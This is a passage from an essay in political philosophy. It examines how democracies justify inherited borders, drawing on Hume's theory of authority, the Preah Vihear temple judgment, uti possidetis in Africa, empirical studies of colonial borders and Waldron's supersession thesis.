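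If a government lacks consent, its people can say so and elect another one, but there is no second people who could give or refuse consent to the first one's membership. Näsström accepts this but denies that it is a defect for which history has to compensate. Because no people can fully account for its own membership, the question of who belongs stays open, and those who have been left out can keep making new claims. She therefore regards the gap as productive, and finds it within the idea of government by consent itself.

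Her comparison shows that we can criticise the composition of a people without having a procedure for approving it. That seems right, and it fits the example of the homelands, where the policy was wrong regardless of who might have voted on it. It is less clear that the gap is always productive. In Mississippi, disagreement about who belonged to the people eventually helped black citizens win the vote, but the same kind of disagreement has also led armies to expel people who, they said, had never belonged. When membership is an open question, people can make both kinds of claim, and the openness does not favour the better one.

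Näsström also objects that theorists who leave the people to history submit its legitimacy to "the arbitrary and asymmetrical forces of the present". Somebody keeps each border in place today and decides who may question it, even though the wars and bargains that produced it are over. Under the Good Friday Agreement, for instance, a vote on Irish unity must take place if a majority in Northern Ireland seems likely to support it, and a minister in the British government judges whether that is so. Even if the minister judges fairly, one of the two states with a stake in the border controls when the question comes up, and it has that power because it already governs the territory.

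### Leaving every boundary open

Radicals would respond by treating every boundary as permanently open to challenge, especially from the people it excludes. For example, foreigners seriously affected by a state's decisions might demand a part in making them, and no constitution could close the matter. As Miller describes it, this view leaves boundaries to political struggle between groups with opposing interests and does not try to give the definitive answer a philosopher might want.

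Miller replies that democracy seems to need a relatively stable demos, which can make coherent decisions over time, and that constant contestation puts this at risk. For example, a government that borrows money to build a railway relies on much the same people being there in thirty years to pay for it. Voters who lose an election accept the result partly because they expect another chance with roughly the same electorate. If a group could leave whenever it lost, it could also get its way by threatening to leave.

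Northern Ireland partly supports Miller's objection. Its people have argued about the border for a century, and many still vote for a party because of its position on the border rather than on hospitals. The power-sharing government has collapsed repeatedly, and twice since 2017 it did not sit for around two years or more. Yet elections went ahead, the losers did not take up arms, and the electorate stayed much the same from one vote to the next. Quebec has debated independence since the 1960s while remaining a well-run democracy. The objection is therefore a reason not to move boundaries often and, less strongly, not to let the boundary dominate every election. It does not show that people should be unable to challenge a boundary.

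In *The Time of Popular Sovereignty*, Ochoa Espejo treats a people as an ongoing process, which suggests that we need not choose between a fixed people and a permanent dispute. On this view, a demos can govern itself without being complete or finally settled, just as people can speak a language that is still changing. This allows both stability and revision, but it gives no guidance on which revisions to make.

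The lack of standards is a more serious problem for the radicals than the risk of instability. Maltais, Rosenberg and Beckman argue that declaring the problem insoluble takes away the means of criticizing ordinary ideas about who may vote, although those who do so often think it gives them critical distance from those ideas. If there are no standards for a proper demos, an excluded minority's demand to be let in is no better founded than a majority's demand to throw it out. The two sides can only struggle, and the stronger will tend to win. Näsström's complaint that taking the people from history hands it over to unequal forces therefore also applies to settling the question by struggle, since most inherited borders are the results of earlier struggles.

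### A presumption and what would rebut it

The argument for keeping existing boundaries supports only a *rebuttable presumption*, which in law is something a court takes to be true until somebody proves otherwise. Courts in many countries, for example, presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead, but the presumption lapses if he is found alive. Similarly, a state may go on using its existing boundary, and anyone who wants to change it must show why. The main reasons for this presumption are that politics needs a fairly stable electorate and that changing borders is disruptive. The failure of democratic theory adds only a little support, by making it less likely that a challenger can prove that her boundary is the one correct answer.

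Luque argues, against the political scientist Daniel Philpott, that wanting a different border is not enough to justify changing it. Philpott thinks that any group within a defined territory that wants to govern itself has at least a provisional right to do so, and that if its members disagree, the majority in that territory should decide. Luque imagines that 51 per cent of Catalans want to leave Spain, while 90 per cent of the people of Spain as a whole, including some Catalans, want Catalonia to stay. Philpott would count only the Catalans, because he thinks nobody's autonomy includes a right to restrict someone else's. But this assumes that Catalans and Spaniards are already two separate groups, which is the point in dispute. Luque concludes that a wish to secede matters but does not guarantee a right to secede unilaterally.

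The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar position in 1998, three years after Quebec voted to stay in Canada by about one percentage point. It held that Quebec had no right to leave unilaterally under Canadian or international law. But if a clear majority of Quebeckers voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. Such a vote would start negotiations that could change the existing border, without deciding their outcome in advance.

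Evidence that the border prevents people from governing themselves as equals should count for more than a bare wish to move it. If a state denies the vote to people it rules, or redraws its border to get rid of them, every serious account of democracy condemns its present demos. The first remedy is usually to give them the vote, which leaves the border where it is. The case for moving the border is stronger when people already have equal votes and this has not helped. Miller mentions societies in which the majority uses its position to settle every cultural question in its own favour. The sign of this is a minority that loses on the same issues in election after election, as Catholics did in Northern Ireland for fifty years, rather than a single defeat.

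The challenger also has to offer a better alternative. A united Ireland in 1920 would have turned more than 800,000 northern Protestants into a minority under a government most of them rejected, so it might only have replaced one unhappy minority with another. The Jura procedure addressed this problem by letting areas that had lost the first vote choose again. The challenger must also consider the less drastic changes that Miller lists, such as giving certain decisions to a smaller or larger unit. If home rule or power-sharing would solve the problem, the presumption in favour of the border stands, although the arrangements inside it have to change.

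The more harm a boundary change would do, the stronger the case for it should have to be. Its advocates have much less to prove if both sides agree to part, as the leaders of the Czechs and Slovaks did in 1992. If the change would probably start a war, they need evidence of a very serious wrong. The rapporteurs on Åland applied roughly this standard when they allowed secession only as a last resort.

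In a court, however, a judge who belongs to neither side decides whether someone has rebutted a presumption. The separatists of the Jura could appeal to a federation above Bern, and Quebeckers to a constitution, but states disputing their own border often have no higher authority to appeal to. Ireland did get a tribunal of sorts, a commission set up by the 1921 treaty between Britain and the Irish leaders to adjust the border according to the inhabitants' wishes, as far as economic and geographic conditions allowed. Its chairman, a South African judge whom the British government had appointed, held that it could correct the line but not remake Northern Ireland. Its proposals therefore left almost all of Tyrone and Fermanagh in Northern Ireland, though both had Catholic majorities. When a newspaper leaked the proposals in 1925, the governments in London, Dublin and Belfast agreed to suppress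 the report and keep the border as it was.

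## Long possession and acquiescence as grounds for inherited borders

The line that the three governments left in place in 1925 is now more than a century old. Its defenders can appeal to its age, which nobody could do at the time, and many people feel that a border that has stood for a hundred years has some claim that a new one lacks. It is hard to say what that claim is. Most of us would not say that a stolen painting gradually becomes the burglar's if he keeps it long enough. Anyone who thinks states can acquire rights this way has to explain what the passing of time adds.

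### Hume's five sources of authority

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the objects of allegiance*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), assumed that people should normally obey some government, because society would fall apart if they didn't. He then asked which one. Hume thought that choosing whichever government serves the public best would be disastrous, however natural it may seem, because people would never stop arguing about which one that was. He compared the problem with property. Everyone gains if possessions are secure, but nobody's would be if we kept reassigning houses to whoever could make the best use of them. We need a rule that people can apply without much argument, even if it looks rather frivolous.

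Hume found five such rules and put *long possession* first. Almost every royal house and republic began with a usurpation or a rebellion, so hardly any had a good title at the start, and "Time alone gives solidity to their right". People who have always obeyed the same rulers come, through habit, to feel that they ought to. A man soon feels that a horse or a suit of clothes is his, but "a century is scarce sufficient to establish any new government". Established rulers can add to their powers in less time. Hume wrote that the kings of France had been absolute for only about two reigns, yet Frenchmen already found it extravagant to talk of their liberties.

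Where nobody has ruled for long, Hume thought *present possession* was enough to give a right to rule. He admitted that we don't apply this rule to private property, because letting whoever holds a horse keep it would encourage robbery. In politics, he thought the need for peace outweighs that worry, since changes of government bring bloodshed. Most Roman emperors had no title except military force, and he thought it absurd to conclude that the known world had no lawful government for centuries. He thought *conquest* resembles present possession but gives a somewhat stronger claim, because people admire conquerors and detest usurpers.

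When the founder of a monarchy dies, *succession* usually gives the throne to his son. Hume explained this partly by the father's presumed consent, the example of private inheritance and the heir's many followers, but thought imagination also plays a large part. People already associate the prince with the throne, so making him king seems natural. Finally, *positive law* can establish a form of government, but its authority derives from whatever gave the legislature its own, and is somewhat weaker. If an ancient legislature suddenly replaces the whole constitution, few subjects will feel bound by the new one unless it is plainly for the public good.

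This fits Ireland in 1920 quite well. An old parliament made a sudden change, and northern Catholics, who could not see what good it did them, did not feel bound by it. A statute and present possession supported the border at the time, and long possession now supports it too.

Much of Hume's argument is psychological, though. Admiration for a conqueror may explain why people obey him, but it is a poor reason to obey. Hume saw less of a gap between explanation and justification than most people would, because he thought general opinion was the only standard for settling moral questions. Anyone who separates the belief that a government has authority from its actual right to rule will find only one real justification among Hume's reasons, the need for peace.

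### The man asleep on the ship

Many of Hume's opponents believed that governments get their authority from the consent of the governed, originally through a contract among their ancestors. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that nearly all the governments on record began in usurpation, conquest or both. Even in the English Revolution of 1688, which his opponents admired, a majority of seven hundred men decided for nearly ten million people. He reckoned that at Athens, fewer than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had ever voted on them.

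Hume's opponents could say that people consent tacitly by staying in a country they could leave. Hume answered that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, since he would drown if he left.

He also imagined a usurper who drives out the lawful prince and keeps such good order among his troops that nobody complains for ten or a dozen years. Then the prince returns with a foreign army, and the people receive him with joy. They lived as quietly under the usurper as they do under the prince. If living quietly under a ruler amounts to consent, they consented to both, so consent cannot explain why one had a better title than the other.

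Hume allowed that consent, where it really exists, is the best foundation for government. He thought the clearest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who knows a country's laws before settling there. By that standard, the woman from Donegal who moved to Derry has done more to accept British rule than a neighbour who was born there.

According to Hume, most subjects consent to a ruler because they think long possession has already given him a title to rule, not because they think their consent gives him one. If people likewise accept a border only because they believe it is rightful, their acceptance can hardly be what makes it rightful.

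### A fence in a neighbour's field

The past might count in other ways. Suppose a farmer puts up a fence ten metres inside her neighbour's field. If the neighbour agrees to let her have the strip, she holds it by *consent*. He must know what he is agreeing to and be able to refuse, but no time has to pass. If he walks past the fence every day, could easily complain and never does, after some years he has *acquiesced*. Time matters here only as evidence, since a week's silence might just mean he was busy.

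*Prescription* gives time a larger role. A squatter who has openly occupied unregistered land in England for twelve years can generally keep it, even if the owner lived abroad and never heard of him. The owner loses his right because he could have found out and did not act in time, so the rule does not need to presume that he agreed.

The farmer may also have built a barn on the strip and planned her retirement around it. Her *settled expectations*, which take time to form, are a reason not to throw her off, even if the neighbour didn't know she was using the strip or objected to it. They don't necessarily make the strip hers, because a court could let her keep the barn but require her to pay rent.

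### What Siam did not say

The International Court of Justice decided the *Case concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962) on the basis of acquiescence between states. The temple is an ancient sanctuary on a promontory high above the Cambodian plain. Thailand occupied the temple after Cambodia became independent in 1953 (Pratap, 2023), and Cambodia took the dispute to the Court.

A 1904 treaty between Siam (now Thailand) and France, which conducted Cambodia's foreign relations, set the frontier in these mountains along the watershed. One judge at the International Court of Justice (1962) pointed out in a separate opinion that the temple had until then stood in Siamese territory. A joint commission was to settle the exact line, but its minutes record no decision about the stretch near the temple, and it never met to approve a map. Siam lacked the means to draw its own maps and had asked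 French officers to do so. The officers finished eleven maps in 1907, and one put the whole promontory in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the true watershed ran along the edge of the cliff, which would have left the temple on the Thai side.

The judges agreed with Thailand that the map had bound nobody when it first appeared. They then asked whether Siam had later accepted it, and found that it had missed opportunities to object over fifty years. In 1908 the Siamese government received fifty sets of the maps, and its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more. In 1930 the prince, by then in charge of ancient monuments, visited the temple, where a French official received him under a French flag, and Siam did not protest. Its own surveyors concluded in 1934–35 that the line on the map was wrong, but in 1937 its survey department still produced a map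 with the temple in Cambodia. In 1947 a commission heard Thailand's complaints about several other parts of the frontier, but Thailand did not mention the temple, and it did not challenge the map until 1958.

Thailand replied that it had no need to complain because it had held the temple all along. It also claimed it had accepted the map only because it thought the line followed the watershed. The judges pointed out that these defences were inconsistent, because if Siam had believed the map, it had also believed that the temple was Cambodian, and its officials had been knowingly trespassing there.

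The International Court of Justice decided for Cambodia by nine votes to three. It relied on a Latin maxim that someone who stays silent seems to consent if he could and should have spoken, and inferred from Siam's silence that Siam had accepted the line in 1908–09. It added that, even if this was doubtful, Thailand could no longer deny having accepted the line, because it had enjoyed the treaty's benefits for fifty years while France and Cambodia relied on its acceptance. The judges also thought that the two sides had wanted a final settlement, and that a frontier either state could reopen whenever somebody found a mistake in it would be "completely precarious".

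People who defend old borders by long possession get less support from this case than they might expect. Cambodia won because Thailand had failed to object and because Cambodia could point to a treaty and a map that Thailand had known about, not because it had held the temple for a long time. France had done very little there, and a Thai guard had been at the temple since 1940.

### Silence under threat

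Silence kept out of fear is not acquiescence, and Koo (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo*, thought that fear of France explained Siam's silence. Prince Damrong's daughter, who had been with him at the temple, told the Court that he had privately thought the French display impudent. He did not ask his government to protest because, she said, "we only give the French an excuse to seize more territory by protesting". French gunboats had sailed up the river to Bangkok in 1893, and France had then occupied the port of Chanthaburi. Koo wrote that most Asian states had similar experiences with Western powers at that time. He also doubted that anyone in 1908 would have noticed the temple on the map, where it was only two and a half millimetres from the frontier.

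Evidence that the judges apparently did not have makes this less clear. In March 1911 the Siamese interior ministry told local officials not to protest about French activity at the temple, because it thought the temple was probably in French territory. This suggests that Siam was silent at least partly because it believed the map, although a ministry that expected to lose any dispute with France would have had a motive to decide it had no case. Fear is also a weaker excuse for Thailand's later silence. Thailand did not answer four notes that France sent about the Thai guards in 1949 and 1950, when France was fighting a war in Vietnam and was unlikely to attack Bangkok.

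Koo seems right about the period before 1940, and the majority has a better case about the period after it. The judges' appeal to the benefits of the treaty is harder to accept for either period. These benefits included a stable frontier, which Siam could not have refused without inviting another war. Benefiting from that frontier doesn't show that Siam agreed to it, just as benefiting from a ship that stays afloat doesn't show that the man in Hume's example agreed to the voyage.

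### Whose silence counts

In the temple case, the judges considered only the silence of governments and officials. This mattered little at Preah Vihear, which the Court described as a small, deserted area, but it matters much more where people live. In 1907 Siam ceded Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon to France. According to Koo, the negotiators had a first draft on 14 March and signed the treaty on the 23rd, which left no time to ask the inhabitants. Siam could have objected to the new frontier through its diplomats, but a farmer in Battambang had no such channel.

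International lawyers treat each state as one person for a practical reason, since they could never finish a case if every resident's opinion counted. But this can hide the objections of people who live in the disputed territory. The Dublin government gave up its claim to Tyrone and Fermanagh when it accepted the Irish border in 1925, but the Catholics of those counties had not given up theirs, and many still objected at the time of the 1973 border poll. The British government could fairly hold Dublin to its acceptance of the border, but it could not use that acceptance to answer those Catholics.

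The votes on the Good Friday Agreement are much better evidence that people accepted the border. About 71 per cent of voters in the north and 94 per cent in the south approved the agreement, and so accepted the border until a majority in the north wants to change it. These people knew what they were voting on and could safely have voted against it. But this was consent, and it would have counted just as much if the border had been five years old.

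### Whether time can make a title

The American philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Boundaries of Authority*, argues that many states' claims to territory have no moral justification. Following John Locke, he thinks a state rightfully holds only the land of people who freely put themselves and their land under its authority. If someone takes that land unjustly, the right of the original owner or the heirs can survive "any number of unjust transfers of the thing over any period of time". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, which quotes this passage, also describes his example of the United States moving its southern border several miles into Mexico, governing the new strip fairly and making everyone there a citizen. Most of us think that these Mexicans would still have a complaint, and if they have one on the first day, it is hard to say when they would lose it.

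The reviewer objects that the rights Simmons defends last too long. Vikings conquered the English kingdom of Mercia more than a thousand years ago. Suppose an amateur genealogist proves that his ancestors were mostly Mercians. Simmons's theory would seem to entitle him to something, if only an apology or a symbolic share of the land, even though he is content where he lives and does not want to restore the kingdom.

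In *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights*, Miller finds a gap in Simmons's theory. Simmons thinks people first come to own land by using it in their projects. Miller asks why, if Peter loses interest in his land and Jane builds her life around it, she should not come to own it in the same way. Jeremy Waldron's supersession thesis gives a related answer, that changed circumstances can make a holding just even if it began in injustice.

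Simmons's test is also impractical, because hardly any state could pass it. In *Permissive Theory of Territorial Rights*, Ypi doubts that we could find a single state with a clean historical title. But she points out that judging states only by their present conduct is no better, since it would excuse anyone who occupied other people's land and built a perfectly just state on it.

Simmons is probably right that the passage of time alone doesn't change who has a claim to land. If a state seized an island, expelled the inhabitants and left it empty for a century, while their descendants waited on the nearest coast and kept asking to go back, their claim would seem about as good as ever. The case would be much harder if three generations of settlers had grown up on the island, because sending the descendants home might make the settlers homeless. The settlers would have expectations of their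 own, and many of them would have done nothing wrong.

Those expectations belong to the settlers, though, not to the government that sent them. They are a strong reason to let the settlers stay and a much weaker reason to let that government go on ruling the island. Similarly, a Protestant family in Belfast has every right to remain there, whether Belfast is in the United Kingdom or a united Ireland.

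### Hume's reply

Hume would not have been troubled to hear that no state has a clean title to its territory, since he thought the same of private property. Every field and house, he argued, must at some point have changed hands through fraud or injustice, and no title would survive a full inquiry into its history. He also did not think consent provided a firmer foundation. In his view, we ought to keep promises and obey governments because society could not manage otherwise, so we gain nothing by deriving the duty to obey from a promise.

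This is a good argument against reopening old borders by force. It applies to Preah Vihear, where the Court's judgment did not end the dispute. Thai and Cambodian soldiers fought near the temple between 2008 and 2011, and again along the border in 2025. Neither side's maps or grievances seem worth a war, though they may deserve a hearing.

The argument doesn't support a permanent right, however. It gives no reason to refuse a change that both sides accept, and Hume made exceptions for grievous tyranny and for cases where the public good clearly requires a change. Age also matters only indirectly. An old border is usually safer to keep because people have become used to it, but sometimes they haven't. Hume noted that the house of Lancaster held the English throne for about sixty years while its rivals seemed to gain supporters every day. After a century, only some people in Northern Ireland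 have come to accept the border.

His rule about conquest is also hard to defend as a way to keep the peace. If a conqueror gains a title by winning, and a stronger one by keeping the territory, ambitious rulers have a reason to start wars. A rule that protects existing borders can reduce this danger only if it also denies its protection to anyone who breaks it.

### Ruling a place and deciding who counts

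Even a perfect title to territory does not settle who a state's members are or how much outsiders should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* points out that a state is more than a membership organisation, because it also exercises authority over a place. In 1962 the judges decided which state had authority over the temple and ordered Thailand to withdraw its guards. They did not decide which people in Cambodia should have a vote, or how much weight its government should give to villagers on the Thai side of the cliff.

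Acquiescence can't fill this gap, because people who stay silent accept only the claims that someone has actually made. In the example of the town that wants to dam its river, the farmers downstream may never have disputed that the upper valley belongs to the town. They have accepted that the town can build roads and collect taxes there, but not that it may flood or dry out their fields without considering their interests. If the town claimed that right too, they would probably object at once.

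A state might make such a claim openly and for a long time. Switzerland's federal electorate was all male from 1848 until 1971. That was long enough to establish a new government even by Hume's standard, and by then few people disputed the federal authorities' right to govern. But hardly anyone would now say that the men had acquired a right to exclude women, or that the women would have lost their claim to the vote if they had protested less.

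Hume's argument from peace explains the difference fairly well. Two governments cannot both run Tyrone, so it may matter more that people know which one is in charge than that it is the best one. Counting another person's interests does not create a rival government. It can have drawbacks, and every new voter makes each existing vote count for slightly less, but Switzerland could let women vote without reopening the question of which country Geneva belonged to.

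Settled expectations give a state's members some special claims. A Swiss pensioner who paid contributions for forty years can expect a pension from Switzerland that a French pensioner across the border cannot. Her claim comes from what she paid and what the state promised her, so it would be just as strong if the border had moved the year before she started work. Her claim also does not entitle the Swiss government to pollute the French pensioner's drinking water.

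## Borders drawn by conquest and colonial rule

In May 1956 the people of British Togoland, a strip of West Africa under United Nations supervision, voted on whether to join the neighbouring Gold Coast, which was about to become independent as Ghana. About 58 per cent voted to join. In the south, where most people were Ewe, a majority voted against, partly because many hoped to reunite with the Ewe of French Togoland next door. Conquest affected the result even without any rigging of the count. The voters formed a single electorate only because Britain and France had captured German Togoland in the First World War and divided it between themselves. An electorate of all the Ewe might well have chosen differently.

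Hume admitted that nearly every state began in conquest, but thought people should obey their government anyway for the sake of peace. Someone can accept that duty without thinking that conquest should determine who votes. If a boundary resulted from a wrong, using it to define the demos makes who counts depend on that wrong, even in a vote on whether to put it right. This objection is more serious than arbitrariness. Sweden's old rule of driving on the left was arbitrary but wronged nobody, whereas Britain and France divided Togoland to suit themselves.

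A defender of these borders can answer that a border's origin doesn't show how well it works now. Whether this is a good answer depends on the complaint, and there are at least three.

One complaint is that somebody took people's land. Around Kericho in Kenya, the British evicted Kipsigis and Talai families to make room for tea estates. Their descendants want land or compensation, and would want it just as much if Kenya's borders ran somewhere else. A second complaint, which the Ewe had, is that a border divided a people or forced it into one state with strangers. A third is that an old exclusion still harms people. Kenya's Nubians descend from soldiers whom the British brought from Sudan. For decades after independence, officials made them go through special vetting to get the identity cards that most other Kenyans got routinely.

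Time can weaken a claim to land once other people have built their lives there. It can also reconcile people to a division. Austria's assembly voted to join Germany after the First World War, but the victors forbade it, and hardly any Austrians want to join Germany today. But time doesn't remedy a harm that continues. A Nubian whom an official turned away in 2005 was wronged that year, and the practice wronged more people the longer it lasted.

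### Stopping the clock

*Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* recounts that in 1958 a conference of political and trade union leaders from across Africa rejected the colonial borders and called for their readjustment. By 1964 many such leaders were running governments. Meeting in Cairo that July, the heads of state of the Organisation of African Unity (1964) pledged "to respect the borders existing on their achievement of national independence". Without claiming that the borders were fair, they gave three reasons in the preamble: border problems were a "grave and permanent" source of dissension, outsiders were scheming to divide African states, and the borders were "a tangible reality".

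They still supported self-determination, and at the same meeting they condemned Portugal for denying it to the peoples of its African colonies. They also referred for study Ghana's proposal for a single government of all Africa, which would have made the borders matter much less. Somalia and Morocco, which both claimed land across their borders, did not accept the pledge.

Lawyers call this approach *uti possidetis* (Latin for "as you possess"), the rule that new states keep the administrative borders they had at independence. The former Spanish colonies in America had used it in the nineteenth century. The rule can immediately turn a line between two districts of one empire into an international border.

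The International Court of Justice explained the rule at length in *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso / Mali)* (1986). Both countries had belonged to French West Africa, and they disputed a band of arid land that included the Beli, a watercourse that shrinks to eleven pools in the dry season. They went to war over it in December 1974. A few months later, Mali's president said that a country of 1,240,000 square kilometres could not justify fighting for a scrap of territory 150 kilometres long. Fighting broke out again while the case was before the Court.

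Both governments had asked the judges to respect the frontiers inherited from colonisation, and neither had authorised them to decide by what seemed fair. The judges therefore tried to find out where the French had left the line in 1959–60, and did not have to consider whether it was a good place for a border.

The judges explained that the rule was meant to protect new states from "fratricidal struggles provoked by the challenging of frontiers". They admitted that it seemed to conflict "outright" with the right of peoples to self-determination, but answered that African states had knowingly chosen it because they needed stability to survive and develop. They compared the rule to a photograph of the territory at independence, since it preserves the borders of that moment and does not restore earlier ones.

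When new states keep their colonial boundaries, which countries exist depends partly on the date of independence. France created the colony of Upper Volta in 1919 and abolished it in 1932, dividing its districts among three neighbouring colonies. A French law restored it within its 1932 boundaries in 1947. It became independent in 1960 and took the name Burkina Faso in 1984. If France had left West Africa in 1940, there would have been no such country under the same rule, and its people would have voted in Mali, Niger and Ivory Coast.

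The rationale for the rule is a good reason to leave a border alone, but it doesn't show that the border was ever just. The rule also prevents fewer wars than one might hope. Burkina Faso and Mali both accepted it but fought twice because they disagreed about where the French line ran. Still, the rule gave them a question that judges could answer, and Sovereign Limits' *Burkina Faso–Mali* reports that both countries accepted the judgment and marked out the frontier. The rule also allows governments to change a border by agreement, and only stops one of them from changing it alone.

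### Kenya at the Security Council

On 21 February 2022 Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states, and the UN Security Council held an emergency meeting that evening. In *Statement to an Emergency Session of the UN Security Council*, Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani (2022), compared Ukraine's position with Africa's. He said that colonial powers had drawn Africa's borders, and that people on either side of every border shared a history, a culture and a language. If Africans had insisted on states of a single race, religion or ethnic group, he said, "we would still be waging bloody wars these many decades later".

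Three days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Kimani said that African states had kept their inherited borders "not because our borders satisfied us", but because they wanted something greater, "forged in peace". They hoped to make the borders matter less through political and economic integration. He did not claim that the borders were just, or that time had made them so. He called the wish to join one's kin across a border normal and understandable, and objected only to pursuing it by force.

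This argument is more persuasive from Kenya than it would be from Britain, because a colonized country may have good reasons to leave past wrongs behind, while a colonizer who asks others to do so is suspect. Even so, the "we" in Kimani's speech mostly refers to governments. In 1962 a British commission found that the Somalis of northern Kenya overwhelmingly wanted to join Somalia. Britain left them in Kenya, and when Kenya's leaders made the Cairo pledge, their army was fighting an insurgency in the region.

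Kimani may still be right that redrawing the borders would have led to more and worse wars. But the Somalis of northern Kenya suffered much more for that peace than people in Nairobi did. They could accept his argument about war and still think the rest of the country owed them something in return, starting with equal treatment as citizens.

### What the colonial borders did

Kimani also said that the officials who drew the borders had "no regard for the ancient nations that they cleaved apart". Social scientists have studied how careless those officials were and how much harm the borders still do.

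*Artificial States* (Alesina, Easterly and Matuszeski, 2006) calls a state artificial if its borders do not match the division of nationalities that people there want. Because no worldwide survey has asked people what borders they want, the paper uses two substitutes: how far a country's borders split ethnic groups between it and its neighbours, and how straight the borders are, on the theory that a colonial official probably drew the straight ones. Easterly calls the second measure "squiggliness" in NYU DRI's *Sudan isn’t the only one*. One can measure it by laying grids of smaller and smaller boxes over a map and counting the boxes that the border passes through. Halving the width of the boxes about doubles the count for a straight border and more than doubles it for a wiggly one.

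Countries that scored as more artificial tended to do worse, politically and economically. But this may have other causes, since straight borders often run through deserts, where it is hard to prosper regardless of borders. *Artificial states?* (2010), a critique from the University of Geneva, calls the idea of natural borders a myth. The objection seems fair, because people also decided which rivers would be borders.

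Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2011), in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, avoided some of these problems by comparing ethnic groups within the same country. They laid today's borders over a map by the anthropologist George Murdock of the homelands of 825 African groups around the time of colonisation. The borders split 28 per cent of the groups. The split homelands were larger and more likely to contain lakes, but otherwise looked much like the others, from their farmland to their political institutions before colonisation. If the groups were alike before the borders were drawn, a difference between them today is probably an effect of the border.

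They then counted more than 64,000 battles, raids and attacks on civilians between 1997 and 2013. In a 2015 draft, they estimated that conflict was about 40 per cent more intense in split homelands. In the published version, the estimate is about 57 per cent more incidents, roughly the effect of having oil in the ground, according to the American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016). Neighbouring countries sent troops into split homelands more often, and rebels fought the government there more often, but riots and protests were no more common.

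The harm went beyond war. Governments were about nine percentage points more likely to discriminate against a split group than against other groups. In surveys of more than 85,000 households in 20 countries, members of split groups had fewer possessions and less education than other people in the same country. These findings strongly support the complaint that colonial borders still leave people worse off, but they give weaker support for redrawing them, because Michalopoulos and Papaioannou compared groups on the existing map, and a new map would have split other groups.

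Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, dispute the idea that Europeans drew Africa's borders in ignorance. They studied the history of all 107 borders between African territories. The Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where Europeans are supposed to have carved up the continent, settled very few of them. Half took their final form in 1908 or later, by which time Europeans had learned a great deal about local conditions. Paine and colleagues found that older political frontiers directly influenced 66 of the 107 borders, and that 47 of these were drawn to follow or take account of precolonial African states. Rivers, lakes and watersheds were the main feature of 63 per cent of the borders, and straight lines were the main feature of only 37 per cent. Alesina and colleagues had estimated that 80 per cent follow lines of latitude and longitude.

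They also divided the continent into some 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and checked which squares contain a modern border. Europeans mostly drew their lines around old African states rather than through them. Other things equal, the frontier of such a state raised a square's chance of containing a modern border from 14 to 24 per cent, while lying wholly inside the state lowered it from 16 to 7 per cent.

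European powers agreed that whoever signed a treaty with an African ruler could claim everything he ruled, so each had a selfish reason to find out how far his territory reached. Britain had a treaty with the Sokoto Caliphate in what is now northern Nigeria, and France spent years collecting evidence that various towns had never belonged to the caliphate. Africans could sometimes use this to their advantage. In 1922 Britain and Belgium agreed on a line that would have cut the region of Gisaka off from Rwanda. The Rwandan king protested with the help of the Catholic Church and got the region back.

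This evidence corrects Kimani's history, but it does little to justify the borders, because Europeans who took account of existing frontiers were still taking land that was not theirs. The harm also fell unevenly, because peoples without a central ruler had no frontier for Europeans to respect. In Togoland, the British redrew their line to reunite the Dagomba kingdom after its ruler petitioned them. They considered doing the same for the Ewe but decided against it because the Ewe had many small polities and no clear outer limit. Both peoples then voted in 1956, and the north helped to outvote the Ewe.

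It may also weaken Michalopoulos and Papaioannou's comparison. If peoples without a state were easier for Europeans to split and for later governments to bully, the border is not the only possible cause of their troubles. Paine and colleagues warn against treating African borders in general as randomly placed, though they do not reject any particular study.

Paine and colleagues think scholars worry too much about peoples the borders divided and too little about peoples the borders forced together. Africa's precolonial states were mostly too small to become separate colonies, so Europeans merged them with neighbours with whom they shared no political history. More careful officials could not have avoided this without creating hundreds of states. If that is right, redrawing borders would do little for people who object to being forced together, and they have more to gain from changes within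 their existing state.

It is harder to measure whether such divisions heal over time. *Colonial Mapmaking*, a study summarised by PoliSciData, found that members of split groups tend to feel less attached to their ethnicity than members of comparable groups that stayed whole. The study attributes this to partition, which disrupted the traditional authorities that had kept those identities alive. The weaker attachment therefore does not show that the divisions have healed or that people have agreed to the conquest.

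### The last water hole

In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, gave the best-known argument that an unjust holding can become just. He imagined several groups on a dry plain, each with its own water hole. While there is plenty of water, each group may keep the others away from its hole. If one group forces its way to a neighbour's hole and drinks there, it acts unjustly, because it has water at home. Then a drought dries up every hole except the neighbour's. The neighbours must now share with anyone who would otherwise die of thirst, so the intruders now have a right to drink there.

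Only the amount of water has changed. The intruders have not apologised or paid for what they took, and hardly any time has passed. Waldron thought the same could happen with land. Settlers in New Zealand or North America may have taken it when they did not need it, but millions of their descendants now live there and have nowhere else to go. He also argued that a claim to land depends partly on the land's place in someone's life, and can fade if people build their lives around something else. He claimed only that an injustice could be superseded in this way, not that any particular one had been.

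One objection is that this rewards waiting, since a thief who expects a drought has good reason to keep what he stole. Waldron replied that the neighbours would have had to share during the drought even if nobody had wronged them, so the intruders gain nothing by force that they could not have had by asking.

This argument works for droughts, which the intruders did not cause, but less well for colonisation, where the people who took the land often also caused the change. If the intruders had invited ten thousand cousins to live by the water hole, the shortage would be real and the cousins' children would need to drink, but the neighbours could fairly say that without the invitation they would never have had to share with so many. Timothy Waligore raises a worry of this kind in *Legitimate Expectations, Historical Injustice, and Perverse Incentives for Settlers* (2017). A government that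 knows settlers' expectations will eventually count has a motive to send settlers.

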